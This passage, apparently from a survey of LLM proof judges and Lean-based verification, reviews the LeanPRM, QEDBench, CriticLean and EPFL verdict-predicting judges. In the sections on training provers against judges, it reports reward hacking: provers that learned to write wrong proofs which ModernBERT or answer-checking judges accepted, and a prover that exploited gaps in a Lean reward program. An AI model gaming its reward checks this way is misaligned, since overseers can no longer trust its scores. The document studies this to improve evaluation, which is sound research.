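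Pairing each correct but odd-looking proof with a similar incorrect one would test whether a judge can tell them apart. For `first_of_nothing`, the incorrect version would end in `= 1`. It looks just as absurd as the original, so a judge that relies on appearance would treat the two alike, while a judge that uses the value `head!` actually returns would accept only the original. Lean could confirm that each incorrect version fails.

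The tendency to reject odd code matters for training because a reward from Lean does not push a prover toward proofs that look normal. If the prover found a correct proof that relied on a default value, a judge like DeepSeek-V4-Pro might well rate it below a conventional proof that fails.

### LeanPRM's sincere attempts

In October 2026, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues released LeanPRM, a collection of proofs in ordinary prose in which Lean supplied the labels. They wanted to train models to check prose proofs step by step, which usually requires people to label every step. Their pipeline works as follows:

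1. Claude receives a theorem and writes a proof in numbered steps. Each step is a sentence of ordinary mathematics with a line of Lean that carries it out. Claude never sees Lean's output, because it would then repair the errors that the project wants to collect.
2. Lean checks the code and finds the first line that fails.
3. A second model call reads the error message and decides whether the mathematics or only the Lean code is at fault. It gets one chance to fix a purely formal mistake. It also discards proofs in which the prose and the code disagree.
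4. Steps before the first failure get the label "correct". The failing step and everything after it get the label "incorrect".

The dataset began with about 17,800 theorems, mostly from two public collections, NuminaMath-LEAN and Lean-Workbook. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote most of the proofs, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the rest. The final dataset has 10,634 proofs (6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect) and 152,005 labelled steps.

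Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues stress that they never told Claude to make a mistake, but their prompt includes the line "It is acceptable if the proof attempt is mathematically wrong", and some attempts look half-hearted. One theorem states that for every bound $N$ there is a number $n > N$ with a certain property. Claude tried $n = 1$, which is obviously not greater than every $N$, and then described the step as the weak point of the construction. A filter removes incorrect proofs in which Claude flags the error in the failing step with words such as "unjustified" or "invalid", but it missed this wording.

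### When Lean rejects a sound step

The hard part is applying a verdict on Lean code to a sentence of prose. In one attempt, Claude had to prove that if $d$ divides $n$, then $2^d - 1$ divides $2^n - 1$. It correctly used the fact that $x - y$ divides $x^m - y^m$, but the Lean line cited it in a form that the installed version of Mathlib doesn't accept. The code fails even though the sentence next to it is mathematically correct.

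To find out how often this happens, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 audit the labels without seeing them. It first read 99 whole proofs from the collection before the final filtering. It disputed only one of the 52 with the label "correct", but it found no error in 20 of the 47 with the label "incorrect". In a second audit, it judged individual steps that the pipeline had flagged as the first error, 30 from each of six classes:

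| Class of error | Steps judged sound |
|---|---|
| Formal: rewriting in the wrong direction | 28 of 30 |
| Formal: misapplied library fact | 26 of 30 |
| Formal: other | 26 of 30 |
| Formal: misused automatic tactic | 23 of 30 |
| Mathematical: unjustified assumption | 13 of 30 |
| Mathematical: invalid inequality | 13 of 30 |

Opus 5 judged 77 to 93% of the steps in the formal classes to be sound, so Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed every proof whose first failure was in one of those classes. They kept the mathematical classes, although Opus 5 also judged 26 of the 60 steps there to be sound. They attribute most of those 26 to the second model misclassifying Lean code that had failed for formal reasons.

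If the same 43% applied to all 4,264 incorrect proofs, the label would mark a sound step as the first error in about 1,850 of them. The true figure could be quite different, because 60 steps is a small sample from only two of the six mathematical classes, and Opus 5 may have missed some real errors. The "correct" labels look much more reliable.

### A benchmark with doubtful labels

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues set aside 200 of the proofs, half of them incorrect, as a test called LeanPRM-Bench. A model gets credit for a proof only if it gives every step the same label the pipeline did. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 71.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 75.3%, Claude Fable 5.1 78.3% and Claude Opus 5 80.3%.

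These scores may be close to the highest a good reader of prose could get. If 43 of the 100 incorrect proofs have a sound step where the label puts the first error, a perfect mathematician would disagree with those labels and score about 78%. This estimate is rough, especially since Opus 5 was both the auditor and one of the models tested.

All four models disagreed with the labels on the same 26 proofs in their original runs. The models may share blind spots, or the labels may be wrong. One of the 26 proofs concerns an olympiad problem, which says that among any 1,985 different natural numbers with no prime factor above 25, there are four whose product is a perfect fourth power. Each number has a pattern recording which of the nine primes below 26 divide it an odd number of times, so there are $2^9 = 512$ possible patterns. If two numbers have the same pattern, their product is a square.

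Step 5 of Claude's proof argues that as long as more than 512 numbers remain, two of them share a pattern and can be set aside as a pair, so $n$ numbers yield at least $(n - 512)/2$ pairs. Read as prose, the argument justifies this count, because each round removes two numbers and adds one pair, and the process stops only when at most 512 numbers are left. However, the pipeline marks this step as the first error, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that the argument doesn't justify the count.

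The real gap seems to be in step 6, which lists the pairs by the square roots of their products and assumes that no two pairs have the same root. But 1 × 16 and 2 × 8 both equal 4². The Lean code for step 5 already lists the pairs by root, which may be why that code failed. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected at step 6, so the benchmark marked them wrong, although theirs looks like the better answer.

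In another of the 26, the proof stops after defining a quantity in step 19. The pipeline labels the last step of an unfinished proof incorrect, even if nothing in the step is false. All four models accepted all 19 steps. The answer format also includes an overall verdict, so a model could accept every step and still reject the proof as incomplete, but the benchmark's score depends only on the step labels.

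### Training on the labels

Noisy labels can still be useful for training. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, to label the steps of LeanPRM's proofs. Unlike a model trained to predict Lean's verdict on code, it reads only the prose. For a proof with an error, the main part of its reward is

$$R_{\text{step}} = R_c \times R_i,$$

where $R_c$ is the share of correct steps that it labels correct and $R_i$ is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. If a proof has steps of both kinds, a model that accepts everything has $R_i = 0$ and one that rejects everything has $R_c = 0$, so neither earns this part of the reward. For a fully correct proof, the model earns it only by accepting every step.

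They also trained two copies of Qwen3-4B in other ways for comparison. One learned from PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels on steps in solutions to shorter problems. The other learned to solve problems and received rewards for right final answers. The table shows the results on LeanPRM-Bench and four outside tests, which use somewhat different scoring rules:

| Test | Untrained | Trained to solve | Trained on human labels | Trained on LeanPRM |
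|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | 48.2 | 48.3 | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Hard2Verify | 37.1 | 33.6 | 63.1 | 72.8 |
| IMO-GradingBench | 53.8 | 52.4 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| PRMBench | 42.5 | 41.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 |
| ProcessBench | 74.3 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 74.9 |

Training on solutions raised the solver's accuracy on its own validation problems from 30.0% to 47.5% but left its score on LeanPRM-Bench unchanged.

The jump from 48.2 to 74.7 partly reflects learning the pipeline's labelling conventions, such as marking the last step of an unfinished proof as wrong. Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench are better evidence, because people labelled their proofs. The gains there are large, although the commercial models still score between 81 and 86 on both. On ProcessBench, human labels worked much better. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect this is because their own labels count a missing justification as an error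 even if the solution remains valid, while ProcessBench's labels do not.

The practical benefit was small in one test. When picking a correct proof from 16 attempts at an olympiad problem, the verifier succeeded 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for random selection.

A proof's source also helps predict whether it is correct. In the collection, three quarters of the NuminaMath proofs are incorrect, compared with 6% of the Lean-Workbook proofs. Rejecting every NuminaMath proof and accepting the rest would give the right overall verdict on 85% of the collection. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues balanced correct and incorrect proofs within each source for training, which removes the incentive to learn this rule. They don't report the balance within the 200 benchmark proofs, where a judge could still benefit from recognising the kind of problem.

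### Human labels and polished prose

Experts can label natural errors without Lean. For *QEDBENCH*, published in February 2026, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues had five models write prose proofs for 272 university-level problems in ten fields, from complex analysis to graph theory. Forty-eight experts graded more than 1,300 proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, with two experts per problem where possible and a third to settle disagreements. A score of at least 0.9 counted as a pass. The grading took over 1,000 hours, about three quarters of an hour per proof.

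Seven LLM judges then graded the same proofs. The experts passed 67.7% of them. Gonzalez and colleagues report how often each judge passed a proof that the experts had failed, and the last column below follows from that figure and the two pass rates:

| Judge | All proofs passed | Bad proofs passed | Good proofs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 88% |
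| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 98% |

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate is closest to the experts', which Gonzalez and colleagues call the best alignment, but a judge could match the experts' pass rate exactly and still pass the wrong proofs. Youden's $J$, the gap between the last two columns, is about 53 points for GPT-5.2 Pro, 48 for DeepSeek-V3 and 23 for Llama.

Gonzalez and colleagues found that the experts marked down proofs that were irrelevant to the problem or rested on false premises, while LLM judges often gave them partial credit for persuasive structure or following the instructions. A proof of the wrong theorem is an extreme test of verification because it may contain no false step. Lean's type checker would reject it immediately.

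They also checked whether the judges preferred mathematical typesetting. Scores from Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick rose slightly with the density of LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulas, but those from GPT-5.2 Pro didn't. The correlations were about 0.17 and 0.16, so typesetting accounts for less than 3% of the variation in each model's scores. The correlations may also arise because better proofs contain more formulas.

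Claude Opus 4.5 is both an author and a judge in FormalRewardBench, so it might favour its own work. Gonzalez and colleagues found that judges favoured proofs by models from their own family by at most 0.033 on the 0-to-1 scale, after adjusting for proof quality and judge strictness. This makes a strong self-preference less likely, although a judge could treat Lean code differently from prose.

The judges' leniency also depended on the field. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were on average 0.36 higher than the experts'. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's were 0.14 lower, perhaps because the experts accepted routine steps that the proofs left out. Changing the rubric made little difference. GPT-5.2 Pro's scores correlated at 0.69 with the experts' under a general rubric and at 0.67 under one that penalised advanced theorems used without proof.

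### Planted or natural errors

Natural errors are more realistic, but they are harder to use in a controlled test. The contrast is clearest between FormalRewardBench's minimal edits and LeanPRM's failed attempts:

| | Minimal edits | LeanPRM |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the error | Claude broke a correct proof on purpose | Claude failed to prove the theorem |
| Correct proof of the same theorem | yes | no |
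| What the judge reads | Lean code | prose |
| Basis of the label | Lean's verdict on that code | Lean's verdict on matching code |

Minimal edits let the designer control length and style, but provers may rarely make the errors that Claude planted. LeanPRM's errors occur as often as they do in Claude's real work, but for that reason they may not represent other models' mistakes. Each theorem has only one proof, so when a judge accepts one proof and rejects another, the topic and difficulty may also differ.

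The label noise comes from moving from Lean to prose, not from using natural errors. For a judge that reads Lean code, "Lean rejects this" is the right label even if the mathematics is sound. LeanPRM-Bench includes the Lean code for every proof, so a designer could use it to test Lean judges on natural errors with almost no label noise. The designer would first have to check for the placeholders `sorry` and `admit` and for `native_decide`, a tactic that trusts Lean's compiler. At least one of the three appears in 605 proofs in the full collection, and at least one training proof that contains `sorry` is labeled "correct".

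To build preference pairs, the designer could have Claude try each theorem several times without seeing Lean's output, then keep one attempt that compiles and one that doesn't. Both proofs would then have the same author and the same aim, unlike those in FormalRewardBench's verbose pairs. The designer would have to drop theorems that Claude always proves or never proves. The failed attempts might still be longer than the successful ones, so the designer would also have to match the two proofs in each pair for length.

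## Judges trained to predict Lean's verdict

Most judges in FormalRewardBench learned from general text or from people's preferences. A developer can instead train a judge on Lean's own verdicts, since Lean can label any number of generated proofs. An earlier paper, *SURGE* (2025), tested how well 21 existing language models predict what programs do without running them. In October 2026, Lazar Milikic and colleagues at EPFL went further by training models specifically for Lean, which they describe in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*.

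### Predicting the verdict, or the reasons for it

Milikic and colleagues collected public Lean proofs, including the broken ones from APRIL, and used a prover to generate more attempts at the same theorems. This gave them 4.84 million programs labeled by Lean, which accepts 44.8% of them. They trained two main judges on these programs.

The classifier, built on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, reads a program and outputs a single word, "true" or "false". The feedback model, built on the smaller Qwen3-4B, copies out the program and adds its prediction of Lean's output, inserting the proof state before each tactic and an error message after the line that fails. The proof counts as rejected if the model writes an error message and as accepted if it reaches the end without one.

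Here is an incorrect proof from the paper, with the names changed:

```
theorem find_x (x : ℝ) (h : 3 / 2 / 3 = x / 10) : x = 5 := by
  have e : 3 / 2 / 3 = 1 / 2 := by norm_num
  rw [e] at h
```

`ℝ` is the type of real numbers, and `rw [e] at h` rewrites the assumption `h` instead of the goal. The rewrite fails even though `h` contains the left side of `e` character for character. Because `e` does not contain `x`, Lean takes its numbers to be natural numbers, for which division drops the remainder. This makes 3/2 equal 1 and both 1/3 and 1/2 equal 0, so `norm_num` has proved that 0 = 0. The numbers in `h` are real, so `rw` finds no match and Lean reports an error. The feedback model predicted that error on the correct line.

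The two judges can also be combined. The classifier screens every proof, and the feedback model checks only those that pass. The combined judge accepts a proof only if both judges accept it.

### How accurate they are

The test set contains 68,932 proof attempts by three public provers on miniF2F and ProofNet. Lean accepts 40.8% of them, so a judge that rejected everything would be right 59.2% of the time.

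| Judge | Agreement with Lean |
|---|---|
| ModernBERT, a small and very fast classifier | 58.6% |
| Classifier | 75.2% |
| Classifier with a stricter threshold | 83.1% |
| Feedback model | 85.1% |
| Classifier and feedback model combined | 87.8% |

The combined judge accepts 97.4% of the correct proofs. This rate and its overall accuracy imply that it also accepts about 19% of the incorrect ones, which gives a Youden's $J$ of about 79 points. Milikic and colleagues didn't test it on FormalRewardBench, which has a different kind of error.

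The feedback model beats the classifier by 9.9 points, but most of that gap comes from the classifier's leniency. The classifier normally accepts a proof if it gives "true" a probability of at least 50%. Raising the threshold to 86%, a value that Milikic and colleagues chose using other proofs, removes 7.9 points. The remaining two points are notable because the feedback model is half the size. However, it took almost three times as much computation to train, and it writes a whole annotated program, while the classifier writes one word. Either the proof states or the extra computation could explain the difference. Training a third model to copy the program and add only error messages would help distinguish between these explanations.

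The feedback model alone also misses many errors. In a sample with equal numbers of correct and incorrect proofs, it accepted 260 of the 1,002 incorrect ones. One of these was a proof that the group elements $x$ and $g^{-1}xg$ have the same order. The proof cites a fact called `orderOf_conj`, but Lean returns an error because nothing by that name is defined. The feedback model treated the step as successful, listed its result among the assumptions, and accepted the proof.

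Mathematical reasoning would not catch this error, because the claim is true and the name is one a Mathlib contributor might have chosen. The model would have to remember that the name isn't in Mathlib.

### Is this verification?

A model that tracks the proof state from tactic to tactic seems to check whether each step follows. The feedback model averages 0.97 on correct proofs and 0.62 on incorrect ones, where 1 means that all its annotations match Lean's exactly. However, some of the predictions behind the 0.97 are easy. After `have e : P := by`, for example, the new goal is `P`, which the model can copy from the line it has just read.

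Accurate states also don't prove that the verdict depends on them. The model might recognise a bad proof in some other way and write the states only because its training examples had them. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) give a reason to take this seriously in *Decodable but Not Faithful*. They trained small models to write explanations alongside claims that a program could check. In one experiment with code, the checker's answer could be read from the model's internal activity 98.6% of the time, yet the explanations described unrelated algorithms.

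Milikic and colleagues cite this result as their reason for comparing the predicted feedback with Lean's. That comparison shows whether the predicted proof states are right, but not whether the model uses them. An intervention could test this. An experimenter could stop the feedback model halfway through a correct proof, replace the last proof state with one in which the next tactic would fail, and let the model continue. If the model relies on its own states, it should then predict an error, but if its verdict was already fixed, it will continue to the end of the proof without predicting one.

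### Training a prover against the judges

Milikic and colleagues then used the judges to train a prover with 8 billion parameters. At each training step, the prover makes eight attempts at each of 128 problems. Checking all 1,024 proofs with Lean takes about 420 seconds of a 1,050-second step, partly because a few slow proofs hold up the rest.

In the hybrid version, Lean and the combined judge start at the same time. The judge finishes after about 90 seconds, when Lean has checked around 43% of the proofs. Training uses Lean's verdicts for those and the judge's predictions for the rest. This shortens the step by 31%, to about 720 seconds.

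The table shows the share of miniF2F problems the prover solved on its first attempt, which started at 53.8%. It also shows how often each judge accepted incorrect proofs early and late in training. The classifier in the table uses the stricter threshold.

| Source of rewards | Problems solved | Incorrect proofs accepted at step 25 | At step 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean alone | 62.4% | | |
| Lean and combined judge | 62.2% | 17.8% | 28.9% |
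| Lean and classifier | 57.6% | 37.0% | 74.1% |
| Lean and ModernBERT | 48.4% | 87.6% | 99.6% |
| Combined judge alone | 59.0% | not reported | not reported |

With the combined judge, the prover did almost exactly as well as with Lean alone, and a second run reached 62.7%. The prover solved only 59.8% when Milikic and colleagues instead cut Lean's time limit from 60 seconds per proof to 13, which also brought the step down to 720 seconds.

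The rising error rates, including the combined judge's rise from 17.8% to 28.9%, have two possible explanations. The prover may have learned to write the kinds of wrong proof that the judge accepts, or it may simply have improved, so that its remaining failures were closer to correct and harder to spot.

For ModernBERT, exploitation is the much more likely explanation. At step 125, it accepted 99.3% of incorrect proofs and agreed with Lean on only 29.0% of all proofs. A judge that accepts nearly everything agrees with Lean about as often as the prover is correct, so only about 28% of the proofs were correct then. The same calculation gives about 52% at step 25, if ModernBERT also accepted nearly all the correct proofs at that step. The prover was getting worse at the task while its rewards indicated otherwise, even though Lean still graded about a third of its proofs.

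The combined judge's good result has also been shown only for a limited amount of training. The 62.2% comes from a prover trained for about 170 steps, and the 28.9% comes from continuing the run to step 250. Nobody knows what would happen in a run several times as long. Lean's share of the verdicts clearly mattered too, since removing it led to a 3.2-point drop.

### Does a better benchmark score mean better training?

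Ulusan and colleagues leave open whether a higher score on FormalRewardBench would mean a better-trained prover. The EPFL results are encouraging for benchmarks in general, because ModernBERT, the stricter classifier and the combined judge ranked in the same order in training as on the test set. But the comparison covers only three judges, with a single training run for two of them, and the test set consisted of real attempts by provers. Scores on FormalRewardBench's planted errors might predict training results less well.

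The judges' accuracy on the test set predicts their order in training better than the size of the gap between them. The combined judge was 4.7 points more accurate than the stricter classifier on the test set, and it produced more than twice the improvement in training (8.4 points against 3.8).

Evidence from outside Lean is less encouraging. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model against judges that compare answers to mathematics problems with a reference answer. Of two closely related judges, the more accurate one was exploited in all three runs on hard problems and the less accurate one in only one run. The first exploit could be predicted by multiplying how often the model already produced a given kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepted it. A judge that is right about almost everything can therefore still be exploited if it has one weakness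 that the model happens to find early.

FormalRewardBench weights its five error types equally, regardless of how often provers make each error. Provers constantly cite nonexistent library facts, so a judge that misses this error could do a lot of harm in training, whereas one that accepts Python might do little harm to a prover that never writes it. To make the score predict a judge's effect on training, a designer could first sample the prover's own failures and weight the error types by how often they occur.

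Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, and the training method explains why. A wrongly accepted attempt at a hard problem is often the only one in its group to earn a reward, whereas on an easy problem several correct attempts earn one too. Its advantage is therefore about 2.6 times as large on hard problems. The original case for reward models was that Lean's rewards are too sparse on hard problems, so the exploitation appeared on the very problems the models were meant to help with.

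### Why judge a proof that Lean can check?

Brando Miranda of Stanford University thinks that much of this effort is misplaced. *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (2026), Miranda's blog post from June, criticises benchmarks that test judges on proofs in ordinary prose, particularly QEDBench. Miranda argues that people turn to LLM judges because nobody can check a long argument line by line, but in mathematics Lean can check it once it is formal. In Miranda's view, finding a proof is the tractable part once there is a faithful formal statement, and Lean's verdict on that proof is not another model's opinion, whereas several LLM judges can agree and all be wrong. No program can settle whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, so that is what remains to be judged. An earlier post, *Asking the Right Question* (2026), likewise recommends that the verifier check the answer and a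 human check the question.

The argument applies with even more force to judges of Lean proofs, which are already formal. If the only question is whether a finished proof is correct, Miranda is right, and nobody should prefer a judge with 87.8% accuracy to the program it imitates. Ulusan and colleagues also want formal verification to have the last word. (Lean's verdict still has to be used with care. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a prover that learned to exploit gaps in a reward program built around Lean, until its developers repaired them.)

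The argument is weaker for prose proofs. A Lean proof shows that a theorem is true, but a student's proof of the same theorem may still be wrong. To grade the student's proof, someone has to translate it into Lean and, if Lean rejects the translation, decide whether the error is in the proof or the translation, as the LeanPRM project found.

There are also jobs for a judge of Lean proofs that don't compete with Lean's verdict, or that compete only on cost.

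The EPFL judge checks 3.5 proofs per second on one graphics processor, about four times as many as 64 parallel copies of Lean on the group's machines. Training the two models in the combined judge took 728 processor-hours, and each training run that uses it saves about 130, so the total savings exceed the initial training time on the sixth run. A laboratory with many more CPUs for running Lean would gain less. The judge can also help when Lean runs out of time. With a ten-minute limit, Lean could settle 797 proofs that had timed out. Of these, 463 were correct, and the judge accepted 80% of the correct ones.

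**Ranking failed attempts.** *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (Liu, Yu and He, 2026) describes a system that repairs failed proofs and uses GPT-5-mini as a judge. Each time a repaired proof still fails, GPT-5-mini is given the old and new versions, with Lean's errors for both, and picks the one that looks easier to finish.

The choice of which failed proof to repair matters. For one theorem, Liu, Yu and He started from ten different failed proofs and tried to repair each one five times. Some starting points nearly always led to a valid proof and others almost never did. But the judge helped only slightly. The system proved 59.28% of theorems from seven real Lean projects with the judge, and 57.16% when it chose between the two versions at random. Those averages are consistent with a difference of about six theorems out of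 more than 300, which could be luck. Liu, Yu and He acknowledge that the judge's choices may not always reflect real progress.

**Style and clarity.** Mathlib's volunteer reviewers send back many proofs for being hard to read or repeating something already in the library, even though Lean accepts them. *ProofJudge* (Caldwell, 2026) tests whether LLM judges agree with the reviewers. It uses 218 pairs, each made up of the version a contributor first submitted and the version Mathlib finally accepted. The judge, which can search the library, scores each version separately on five qualities, such as clear structure and good use of existing results. It passes if the accepted version scores higher.

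Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the reviewers on 80.8% of pairs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the weakest of the six judges, agreed on 63.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. In one case, the first version duplicated a result already in Mathlib. The judge found the result by searching and marked the proof down.

One reason for caution is that rerunning a judge changed between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts. Another is that Claude Sonnet 5 helped select the pairs by picking out revisions with significant differences, so the test may favour differences it is good at detecting. Both versions in each pair are correct, so the labels rest on the reviewers' judgement rather than on Lean.

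### Plausible but wrong statements

Judges can also be tested with wrong examples on the task that Miranda would leave to them. In *CriticLean*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) collected 500 mathematics problems, each with a Lean statement meant to express it. The judge has to say whether each statement is faithful to its problem. Half the statements are correct. Of the 250 incorrect ones, 50 don't compile, which Lean can detect by itself. The other 200 compile, but people found that they don't match the problem.

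One problem asks for a proof that 572 is not a juggling sequence. The digits are the heights of successive throws, measured in beats, and the pattern repeats. Counting beats from 0, the 7 is thrown on beat 1 and the next 5 on beat 3, so both balls land on beat 8, which makes the pattern impossible. The Lean statement defines a function `juggling_sequence` by an unrelated rule about odd and even numbers, and the claim to be proved is that some input gives the output 572. The statement compiles and contains the right name and number, but it has nothing to do with juggling and leaves out the "not".

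These are some of the results, with Youden's $J$ in the last column:

| Judge | Correct statements accepted | Incorrect statements accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6% | 17.2% | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.0% | 24.8% | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained for this task | 88.4% | 14.4% | 74.0 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 60.0% | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 76.4% | 76.4% | 0.0 |

GPT-4o and Gemini are equally good at recognising correct statements but differ in how well they recognise incorrect ones. The prover accepted the same share of correct and incorrect statements. Training Qwen3-32B on labelled examples mainly made it stricter, and it became slightly better at telling correct statements from incorrect ones.

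An imperfect judge like this can still be useful. Peng and colleagues had a model translate 300 problems into Lean and checked the results by hand. They found that 59% were right when the model retried until its statement compiled, and 86% when the statement also had to satisfy their trained judge. The 86% probably covers only the statements that the judge approved, because in another test the judge approved a translation for 52.8% of problems, even with 200 attempts at each.

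The wrong statements in this benchmark are real translation failures. Designers can also plant errors, as Peng and colleagues did for some of their training data, and *FormalRx* (2026) has a list of 29 error types to choose from, including missing assumptions and quantifiers that are too strong or too weak. The difficulty is confirming that a planted error is an error. Take the statement that every natural number has a larger one:

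```
∀ n : Nat, ∃ m : Nat, m > n
```

Swapping the two quantifiers gives the false claim that one number is larger than all numbers, and Lean can check a proof that this claim is false. But changing `>` to `≥` gives a trivially true statement, since `m` can be `n` itself. This differs from the original problem, but Lean can prove both versions, and any two provable statements imply each other, so logic alone can't distinguish them.

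In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) use a stricter test of equivalence, in which the proof of each statement must use the other. A successful proof search can confirm that two statements match, but a failed one doesn't show that they differ. The search found no proof for 70 of 183 pairs of translations that the paper's judges had accepted as faithful to the same original.

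Their main results suggest that judges are now falling behind the translators. Zhang and colleagues took 227 statements from university textbooks and accepted a translation only if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro approved it. On a random sample, this rule agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 54 cases out of 59. With an older translation system built on GPT-5.2, 87.2% of the translations compiled but only 57.7% passed, and people confirmed that most of the rejected ones were wrong. Then GPT-5.2 judged translations by two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It rejected 54 that compiled, and a closer review found real translation errors in only four. (Claude Opus 5.5 was one of the two reviewers, so it was partly marking its own work.)

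People don't always agree on whether a formal statement is faithful. *ReForm* (2025) reports errors of meaning in 16.4% of miniF2F's formal statements, while Ospanov and colleagues found mismatches in more than half. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, pairs of human reviewers agreed on between 76% and 91% of cases. A judge that disagrees with the label on a Lean statement may therefore be right, whereas one that disagrees with the label on a Lean proof is wrong.
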